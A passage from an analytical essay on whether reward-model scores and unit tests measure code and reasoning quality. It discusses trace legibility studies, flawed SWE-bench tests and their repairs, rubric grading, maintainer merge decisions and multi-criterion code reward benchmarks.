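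The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 on first-order transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B solved 58% and ranked second on transfer utility. Across the 36 pairings of model and problem set, accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

That figure makes the conflict look stronger than it is, because it pools three very different sets of problems. The published scores for each set allow a separate calculation:

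| Problems | Average accuracy | Average first-order transfer utility | Correlation across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83% | 45% | −0.25 |
| LSAT | 57% | 48% | −0.06 |
| GPQA | 50% | 55% | −0.13 |

The weaker models benefited less from the traces on the sets where the models that wrote them were more accurate, and this alone produces a negative correlation in the pooled data. Within each of the three sets the correlation is weak and, with only 12 models, not reliably different from zero. The study is good evidence that accurate models don't automatically write useful traces, but much weaker evidence that accuracy makes traces worse.

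Factors other than clear explanation also affect transfer utility. It rises with trace length (a correlation of 0.68), so it tends to favor the kind of long-winded reasoning that PRMBench penalizes. Some traces also reveal the answer early. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded every excerpt that already contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, although the overall rankings stayed fairly similar.

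Still, transfer utility does seem relevant to checking. Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether whole traces were correct. On MATH, when the small models flagged a trace as wrong, they were more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was about 0.9 for Phi-3-Mini. On GPQA, the researchers found no such relationship after controlling for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts.

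### Reward scores when every answer is right

Roytburg and colleagues also scored the traces with two general reward models, one from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and with a PRM from the Qwen family. On 1,761 problems, all 12 models had reached the right answer. A pass/fail verifier would score every response to these problems the same, so any differences in the reward scores reflect something other than whether the answer is right.

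| Reward model | First-order, all traces | First-order, all 12 models right | Second-order, all 12 models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.26 | −0.08 | +0.44 |
| Allen Institute | −0.30 | −0.09 | +0.20 |
| Qwen PRM | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.21 |

The entries are correlations between reward scores and transfer utility, again over 36 combinations of model and problem set. With correctness fixed, first-order transfer utility has almost no relationship with any of the scores. Correlations across individual traces are also near zero, between −0.09 and +0.02. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several correct traces therefore has no reason to expect it to be the most useful one for a weaker model.

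Roytburg and colleagues conclude that reward models ignore legibility beyond correctness, but Skywork's statistically significant correlation of 0.44 with second-order transfer utility doesn't quite fit. This may not mean that Skywork rewards good pacing, however. Second-order transfer utility has a correlation of −0.91 with length, so a reward model that only favored short traces could produce the same figure.

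The near-zero correlations may also be partly due to pooling the three sets. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, and a reward model might give systematically higher scores on algebra than on law-school puzzles for reasons unrelated to legibility. Such differences could hide a relationship within each set. This objection applies less to the PRM, which scores steps on a fixed scale, but the PRM was trained on mathematics, and two of the three sets cover other subjects.

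More fundamentally, the result doesn't show that reward models ignore what makes a solution clear to a person. Developers train general reward models mostly on finished replies to users, while a trace is a set of working notes that often backtracks and repeats itself, so a reward model could score explanations accurately but not traces. The readers in this study were also small language models trying to finish a problem, not people trying to understand one. A direct test would need polished, correct solutions and measurements of how well people can check them.

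### A fact, a relation or a preference

Some features that affect legibility are plain facts about a text that a program can measure, such as the number of words or the share of them that are English. These features are only signs of legibility. The solution that ended with 385 dollars, for example, was muddled even though it was written entirely in English. If legibility consisted of such features, the quality reading could include it as easily as correctness.

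The evidence fits better with the view that legibility depends on both the text and the reader. In all of these studies, it depends on what the reader is trying to do, such as judging a solution in 45 seconds or finishing one from the middle. It also depends on the reader's background. When Roytburg and colleagues used a Qwen model as the reader on a sample of MATH problems, traces from models built on Qwen moved up two places on average, presumably because their style was familiar.

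Different readers can nevertheless agree about which texts are easier. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90, and on the same MATH sample, Llama-3.3-70B, a far more capable reader, ranked the texts in nearly the same order as Phi-3-Mini. These readers are all language models, so people might disagree more. But if people agreed about as much, proponents of the quality reading could treat legibility much like a property of the text, at least when ranking texts.

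Readers can be wrong about how well they can check a text. Kirchner and colleagues count solutions as legible only if readers accept the right ones and catch similar wrong ones. A solution that feels clear may just be persuasive. Raters who choose the clearer-looking of two right solutions therefore provide little evidence about legibility, since nobody has tested whether they would notice a mistake in the same style.

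If reward scores measure quality, legibility can be part of that quality only for a specified reader, as with redundant steps. Suppose bilingual readers correctly judge 90% of solutions that mix English and Chinese, readers who know only English correctly judge 55% of them, and both groups correctly judge 85% of solutions written only in English. If 80% of readers are bilingual, the English solutions are better because the mixed ones average 83%, but if 90% are bilingual, the mixed solutions are better, with an average of 86.5%. A reward model that gives one score for all readers therefore depends on some mix of readers, which its developers usually haven't chosen.

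DeepSeek's appeal to human preferences suggests another possibility, that people simply like text in one language. An experiment could separate this taste from legibility by using bilingual readers who can check English and mixed-language solutions equally well. If they still chose the English ones, they would not be making a mistake, and a reward score that followed their choices would reflect taste. If they had no preference, the earlier preference for English would have come from wanting to follow the argument, and the score would be better described as measuring quality.

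## SWE-bench: unit tests as disputed specifications

Tests can show whether code works even if nobody understands it, provided someone has decided what the code should do. Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, though that statement may not match the theorem its author had in mind. Most software has no such statement. Often there is only a user's complaint and the tests a developer wrote while fixing the problem. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents (language models that explore and edit a codebase by themselves), uses those tests to judge whether a solution is correct.

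### How the tests grade a patch

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each task comes from a problem that a developer has already fixed. The agent receives the issue, which is the original bug report or feature request, and the code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests, which come in two sets:

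- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They should show that a patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They should show that a patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both sets.

Ideally, the tests would accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one, but the developers wrote them to confirm that their own fix worked. As a result, an overspecified test can reject some correct patches because it requires a detail that the issue leaves open, and a weak test can accept incorrect patches because it checks too little.

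### A return value and a function name

The task django-16667 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a form element that lets a visitor choose a year, month and day. According to a report on Django's bug tracker, a request with an enormous number in one of these fields crashes the page with an `OverflowError`.

For impossible dates such as 31 February, which raise a different error, `ValueError`, the code already caught the error and returned the submitted values joined by hyphens. The obvious repair is to catch both errors in the same place. For the year 9223372036854775808, month 12 and day 1, this repair returns "9223372036854775808-12-1". The human fix returns "0-0-0", and the test accepts only that string.

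*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examines the patches that 15 systems submitted for this task. Thirteen made the obvious repair, and none of the 15 passed. The issue doesn't mention either string, and one could defend either. Returning the submitted values treats a huge year like any other impossible date, while returning zeros keeps a useless number out of the rest of the program.

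In pylint-4551, a user complained that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The user hoped to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the test file begins by importing a function called `get_annotation`. The developer who fixed the problem made up this name for a helper function, and it doesn't appear in the user's complaint. If a patch has no function with that name, Python stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file, so a patch that draws the right diagram fails just as an empty one would.

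### What the audits found

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people rating each task. If any of the three saw a severe problem, OpenAI dropped the task. By this strict rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had an unclear description. One test required the exact wording of a warning, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

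The screening missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in pylint-4551.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, the human fix behind sympy-18199 resolved three separate issues, and the agent received the text of only one.
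- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI had picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the human fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks with longer, human-written instructions.

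OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of 286 Pro tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running its code, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The two reviews must have disagreed about at least 49 tasks, and neither covered the 445 that the filter had not flagged.

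### Repairing the instructions

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version of the benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Automatic audits flagged doubtful tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and editing the tasks. The researchers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
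| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

About half of these defects are clear technical faults, such as a grading program that runs out of memory. Only the first two rows concern what the agent had to do. They add up to 156 tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark.

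The engineers fixed those tasks by changing the instructions, not the tests. Each instruction had to state any behaviour of the human fix that the test checked, without explaining how to implement it. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the human fix uses its folder's name without the ending ".app", so the test expects "Sample". Agents had returned "Sample.app" because the original instruction told them to preserve names exactly. The new instruction says to remove the ending, and all five systems in the comparison then solved the task.

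A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if this solution passed the tests.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. This suggests that many of the failures on the old version came from the tasks rather than the models. Some models may also have memorized the human fixes, which were public before those models were trained.

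Dan and colleagues thus show that a disputed test can become a fair one. But the engineers took the name "Sample" from the test and wrote it into the instruction, without discovering that it was the right name. A program can now check objectively whether a patch follows the instruction, but the instruction requires that name because one developer chose to write the code that way.

### How common overspecified tests are

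In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, published in November, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to find overspecified tests automatically. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the issue, but have seen neither the tests nor the human fix. The models were asked whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the tests.

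The models rate each task from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix would pass. A 3 means the tests require one visible choice among several, such as the wording of a message. A 4 means the tests check how the fix is written, for example by requiring a name that does not appear in the issue. The final score is the lower of the two models' scores, so a task counts as overspecified only if both models give it at least a 3.

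Aggarwal and Hu checked this method on 206 tasks with a known answer. Human reviewers had already found the tests too strict in 112 of them, and the two models flagged 89% of these. In the other 94, the 2024 annotators had seen no problem with the tests, and at least 90% of the leading systems had passed with differing patches. The models flagged four of these (4%), and even those flags may be correct. In each case, both models pointed to a specific choice that the issue leaves open, such as the order of a list, and nearly all the systems had made the same choice as the human developer.

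On the full benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. On Verified, the top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap in solve rates stays above 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

Aggarwal and Hu also changed the tests, because a low success rate doesn't show that the failed patches were correct. They had Claude loosen only the test requirements that the issue doesn't specify. The new tests had to fail on the old code, pass on the human fix and accept the patches that had passed before. The researchers then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks, and 61% now passed.

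Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure, as a control, on tasks that neither model had flagged.

| Tasks | Instructions to Claude | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen open requirements, using both models' criticisms | 61% |
| Flagged | The same, without the criticisms | 49% |
| Not flagged | The same, without the criticisms | 0% |
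| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement in any case | 29% |

The third row has a zero because Claude declined to change any of those tests. In the last row, five of the 79 tasks account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed. Most of the patches the researchers inspected for those five tasks missed a case closely related to the reported one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

If all the patches in the 61% were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. In the forced control, the gain is only 2 to 6 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu call the larger figures an upper bound, because a loosened test can be too loose. In pylint-4661, the issue names the standard folder for a user's data, but the original test requires the user's cache folder. None of the 30 systems passed that test. All 30 passed the loosened version,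 but so would a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. Claude both flagged the tests and rewrote them, so the evidence is also less independent than it looks.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Weak tests inflate scores. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests, ran them on both the human fix and the agents' patches, and examined any differences by hand. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. These tests, together with errors in the program that reads the test results, had let 345 wrong patches count as passing. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had gaps, so one agent's patch passed even though it stops with an error when only x has a gap.

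SWE-bench would catch more faulty patches if it ran all of a project's existing tests instead of only the test files that the human developer changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the other tests too and found that between 7% and 8% of the accepted patches from three systems failed at least one of them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder for weaknesses in the tests. A language model wrote tests for code around the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the human fix that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or 19.8%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, most had faulty logic or left part of the problem unsolved.

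Stronger tests can easily become overspecified. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on peculiarities of the human fix. Their main example of a weak test is also open to argument. In django-10973, the task is to pass a database password to another program in a new way, which works only if the password is text. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches don't, so they fail if someone has stored the password as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numbers, so whether this is a bug depends on whether Django should accept a number as a password.

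One system, which combines an agent called TRAE with a ByteDance model, appears in both studies. Its patches passed the original tests on 394 of the 500 Verified tasks.

| Tests | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 394 | 78.8% |
| Strengthened by Yu and colleagues | 311 | 62.2% |
| Loosened by Aggarwal and Hu | 439 | 87.8% |

The stronger tests move the system from first place to fifth on one list of 30 systems, and the looser tests move it from third to first on another. The two corrections are compatible because the first rejects some patches that had passed and the second accepts some that had failed. If both were entirely right, the system would have solved about 356 tasks, or 71%.

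### Grading with a rubric instead

Gerek and colleagues tried to score patches without tests. A language model explores the repository as it was before the fix and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. It is instructed to write criteria that any correct solution should be able to meet. A second model reads a patch without running it and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets, so it can rank two patches that would both fail a pass/fail test.

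These scores agree fairly well with the tests. In a random pair of patches to the same task, one that passed and one that failed, the passing patch scores higher about 83% of the time. But some errors are serious. One patch scored 0.943 although it contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. In another task, four patches made the same change to a setting and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by 0.11 on average.

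For django-16667, the rubric has nine criteria with a total weight of 22. The obvious repair meets them all and scores 1.0. The human fix doesn't return the submitted values in the usual format, so it misses two criteria, with weights of 2 and 3, and scores 17/22, or 0.773. The rubric avoids the test's arbitrary requirement for zeros but imposes the opposite requirement, which the issue doesn't mention either.

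Gerek and colleagues define the ideal criteria as those that a maintainer who knows the repository would set (maintainers decide which changes a project accepts). They acknowledge that no person set the criteria in their study, so the language model had to guess what a maintainer would want.

### Whether "reasonable" is a matter of fact

Defenders of the argument from mathematics and code can say that these are all defects and that people are repairing them. They can also argue that complaints about unfair tests support the view that reward scores measure quality. Anyone who calls a test unfair must believe that some patches are correct regardless of the test result, so correctness can't be defined as passing the tests.

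This is a good reply, but it relies on a standard of what a competent developer would write instead of on the tests. Part of that standard is factual, since one could give an issue to a hundred developers who know the project and count how many of their fixes pass. The second engineer's attempt in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro was a small version of this experiment, though one attempt can't show much. If a fifth of competent developers would write a fix that fails, a single attempt would still pass 80% of the time, while ten attempts would all pass only 11% of the time.

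Even a large experiment would not settle what counts as "reasonable". Aggarwal and Hu tell their models to ignore contrived fixes and fixes that handle only the reported example, but to count a sensible alternative even if few developers would choose it. Someone still has to decide which unusual fixes are sensible and which inputs are close enough to the reported one to matter, and the dispute about numeric passwords depends on those decisions.

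Human reviewers largely agree with each other about the clear cases, and so do models. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) kept only tasks on which all the original annotators had agreed. When two of its authors reviewed those tasks, their agreement was 0.928 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the two models in the study by Aggarwal and Hu reached 0.82 on the tasks with known answers, but only 0.61 on all of Verified and 0.62 on Pro. Some of that drop may come from mistakes by the models, which couldn't see the repository and its conventions.

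The most telling evidence comes from Wang, Pradel and Liu, who examined 77 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests but behaved differently from the human fix. They compared each patch with the issue and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the detail in question. One of these patches lets users save a chart to a file, as the issue requires, but after loading, the chart is no longer attached to the canvas that displays it. The human fix keeps it attached, and the issue doesn't specify which should happen.

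A maintainer might have been able to settle some of the 51 from knowledge of how the project works. In those cases there was a fact that the researchers lacked. In others, the maintainer would have had to make a choice. The quality reading can handle these too, by treating the alternatives as equally good until someone chooses. A fair test would then accept both. But people can still disagree about whether a detail is open, as they do for django-16667:

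| Standard | Returns the submitted values | Returns "0-0-0" |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | Fails | Passes |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Rubric of Gerek and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.773 |

The rubric treats Django's handling of other impossible dates as a precedent, while Aggarwal and Hu think the question is open. Both positions are reasonable, and running the code can't show which is right. By all three standards, a patch that leaves the crash in place is worse than either of these.

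Django's maintainers have since accepted the human fix, so Django now returns "0-0-0", and changing that might break other people's programs. Developers today therefore have a real reason to prefer zeros, but the agents were working on the code as it stood before the decision. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test, so their standard includes more than the tests do. A reward model trained on this test's results would learn to score both a crash and the obvious repair below the human fix. Only the crash's low score would reflect a fact about the code, since the repair would score low for differing from one developer's choice.

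## Code that passes its tests, judged by maintainers and by reward models

A maintainer reviewing a patch also considers things that tests don't check, such as whether other people will be able to change the code later. If those judgments depend on facts about the code, a reward model could learn the facts from them, and the claim that reward scores measure quality would apply to more than correctness. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the results of SWE-bench's tests with verdicts from the projects' maintainers.

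### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had merged into their main code.

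The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, so the researchers told them the patches had passed tests. The researchers also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers did not know who had written which patch, although some may have guessed. Knowing could have affected their verdicts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed automated checks, without requesting more explanation. For every type of change, respondents who rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one outnumbered those who rated it higher. The split was 81 to 39 for added tests and 146 to 21 for refactoring, which restructures code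 without changing what it does. Such caution may be sensible, but identical patches are equally good whoever wrote them. A reward model trained on verdicts from reviewers who know the author might learn to penalize code merely for looking machine-written.

### Adjusting for the human patches

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as the best score a patch writer could expect and divides the models' merge rates by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

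Patches that fail the tests count as rejected. On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply an average test score of roughly 58% and an average merge rate of roughly 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

Dividing by 68% makes sense if maintainers reject some good patches by mistake but never accept a bad one. Suppose instead that they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. A merge rate of 34% would then mean that about 41% of the patches were good (0.68 × 41 + 0.10 × 59 ≈ 34), so the adjusted score of 50% would be too high.

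The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so that last figure may reflect the project, the reviewer or both.

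### Faulty patches and badly written ones

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, had bugs or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to their quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, stresses that many of the rejections were for faults in how the code worked. Those rejections show that the tests were too weak, and better tests could catch such faults. Only the objections to code quality suggest that a good patch needs more than correctness.

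The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches merged than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and still didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers saw a clear improvement, mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

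An objection to the quality of code can be as factual as a bug report. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, that tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch. In one task, an agent has to write a helper function that prints warnings to standard error and use it for every warning in the project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the others directly to standard error.

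The user sees the same text either way, so testing the program's output doesn't reveal the difference. But if someone later makes the helper write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The benchmark rejects the patch for this reason. The objection is a prediction about future edits, and it could be wrong. A complaint that code is verbose may also be such a prediction, or it may only express a taste.

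### What the study leaves open

METR does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches. Better prompting might also have solved many of the problems. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches.

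The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system a year later scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between test scores and merge rates may be quite different for such systems. The study offers weak evidence that the gap is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

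### Why one in 27 can be compatible with the audits

The researchers assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. To check this, they had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a valid patch. In contrast, engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in more than half of the tasks they reviewed. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

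OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had struggled with, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even with random sampling, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

The engineers also judged whether a task was unfair, while the maintainers judged whether a particular patch was acceptable. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, or it can work but have poor code quality. The maintainers merged only about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. If they were equally strict here, one acceptable patch would suggest that two or three of the 27 issues had a working patch.

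The gap remains despite this uncertainty. About 42% of the models' attempts failed the tests. If 3.7% of those were mergeable, the average adjusted merge rate would rise by about 2 points. If 19% were, it would rise by about 12 points, roughly half the gap.

### What the 68% means

People with the authority to merge had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers in the study requested changes to about 15 of them. These maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so their disagreements with the earlier decisions were mostly about finishing touches. METR sees some subjectivity in this last stage.

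One explanation is noise. Whether a patch is good enough may be a fact that maintainers sometimes misjudge, particularly when they can't run the usual checks or question the author. Another is that projects now expect more than they did when they merged these patches. The third is that maintainers simply want different things. More reviews could help to tell these apart:

| Main cause | One maintainer reviews a patch twice, months apart | Two maintainers of the same project review it | Recently merged patches compared with old ones |
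|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Verdicts often differ | Verdicts often differ | Accepted about equally often |
| Changed standards | Same verdict | Same verdict | Recent ones accepted more often |
| Different preferences | Same verdict | Verdicts often differ | Accepted about equally often |

The existing data aren't enough to fill in this table, because only one maintainer read each patch. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them. If every human patch had a 68% chance of acceptance at each reading, two readings would agree only 0.68² + 0.32² = 56% of the time. A maintainer with settled preferences would nearly always give the same verdict twice.

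Even when two maintainers consistently disagree, one of them could be mistaken. One may reject a style because they think it leads to bugs, while the other is sure that it doesn't. Researchers could show each maintainer the other's reasons, as Inglis and colleagues did with mathematicians, and follow the merged code for several years. If the patches that one maintainer preferred needed fewer repairs and took less time to change, that maintainer's judgment was at least partly correct.

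### Merged code as training data

Reviews like these are expensive, so developers of reward models often rely on records of which changes a project merged, though these are a rough guide to quality. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied 8,106 fixes that coding agents had submitted to real projects, which merged 65% of them. They examined 326 that projects had closed without merging. About half of these were closed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the code: another patch had already solved the problem, the issue no longer mattered, the submission had become inactive, or nobody had finished reviewing it.

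Maintainers also merge changes that don't work as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged performance fixes written by coding agents. Eighteen met the study's criterion for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. A reward model trained on these merges would repeat the maintainers' mistakes, even though the effect of each fix on performance could have been measured.

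### Five criteria for code

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, test reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. Each pair tests one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability (including how easy the code is to maintain) or security. To find new pairs, they searched the history of public projects on GitHub, where each recorded change is called a commit:

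1. They collected commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. They used search terms such as "speed up", "memory leak", "dead code" and "sql injection" to find examples for each criterion, then trained small classifiers on these to find more.
3. They kept commits that established projects had merged and not reversed.
4. They had several language models check that each commit had a single, clear purpose.
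5. They had a language model write a request that the code could plausibly answer.

The code after the commit counts as better than the code before it. The researchers combined these pairs with existing datasets, which supply most of the pairs for correctness and speed.

| Criterion | Pairs | Share newly mined from commits | Accuracy of Athene-RM-70B | Accuracy of Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
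| Correctness | about 4,800 | 17% | 87.7% | 94.3% |
| Speed | 1,309 | 18% | 67.1% | 85.0% |
| Memory use | 289 | 87% | 77.2% | 95.2% |
| Readability | 1,499 | 91% | 75.5% | 87.6% |
| Security | 991 | 78% | 78.3% | 94.6% |

Athene-RM-70B had the best average among the existing reward models, and Themis-RM-32B is the largest model Paul and colleagues trained. They call current reward models largely unusable for anything but correctness. That seems too harsh for Athene, but it fits AceCodeRM-32B, a code reward model whose training relied on running tests. It scored 73.7% on correctness, 57.9% on speed and below the 50% expected from guessing on the other three criteria.

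The figures for different criteria measure slightly different things. Most speed labels come from timing both programs, while most readability labels come from changes that developers made and projects merged. A high readability score therefore shows that a reward model can tell which version of the code came after the edit. If such edits usually make code easier to read, it also shows that the model can recognize readable code, but nobody tested that assumption by timing readers.

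### What training on correctness alone leaves out

The Themis models use the Bradley–Terry formula but receive an instruction that can name a criterion, so the same program can get one score for speed and another for readability. Paul and colleagues also trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model, each on a single criterion.

| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
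|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Memory use only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |

Training on correctness alone gives almost the best result for correctness but lowers the result on each of the other criteria by 18 to 25 percentage points, though all remain above chance. The researchers' explanation is that changes that make code faster or safer often also change what it does.

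The criteria hardly seem to conflict in this table. No version falls below 50% on any criterion, and the model trained on all five beats every specialist at its own specialty, though its extra training data may explain some of that. But the pairs are poor at revealing conflicts, because each has a label for only one criterion and the researchers filtered out commits with several purposes. If a change makes a function faster but harder to read, the benchmark records only the gain in speed. To measure conflicts, someone would have to judge the same pairs by all five criteria.

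Tests of generated programs show that code can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Kadam compared 13 current models and found that more capable models wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. On one set of tasks in real projects, the strongest agents wrote code that worked but was insecure about four times in ten. Evidence on trade-offs is scarce, because only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

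### A correlation of 0.075

Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, report that correctness and quality are almost unrelated. They had four older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solve 85 small programming tasks in the language C#, and gave each of the 340 solutions a quality score from 0 to 100. The score is the plain average of five parts:

- the share of tests that the solution passes;
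- how few separate paths there are through the code;
- how shallowly its loops and conditions are nested;
- how well its names follow C# conventions;
- "professionalism", meaning documentation and checks for missing values (though elsewhere the paper calls the fifth part "performance").

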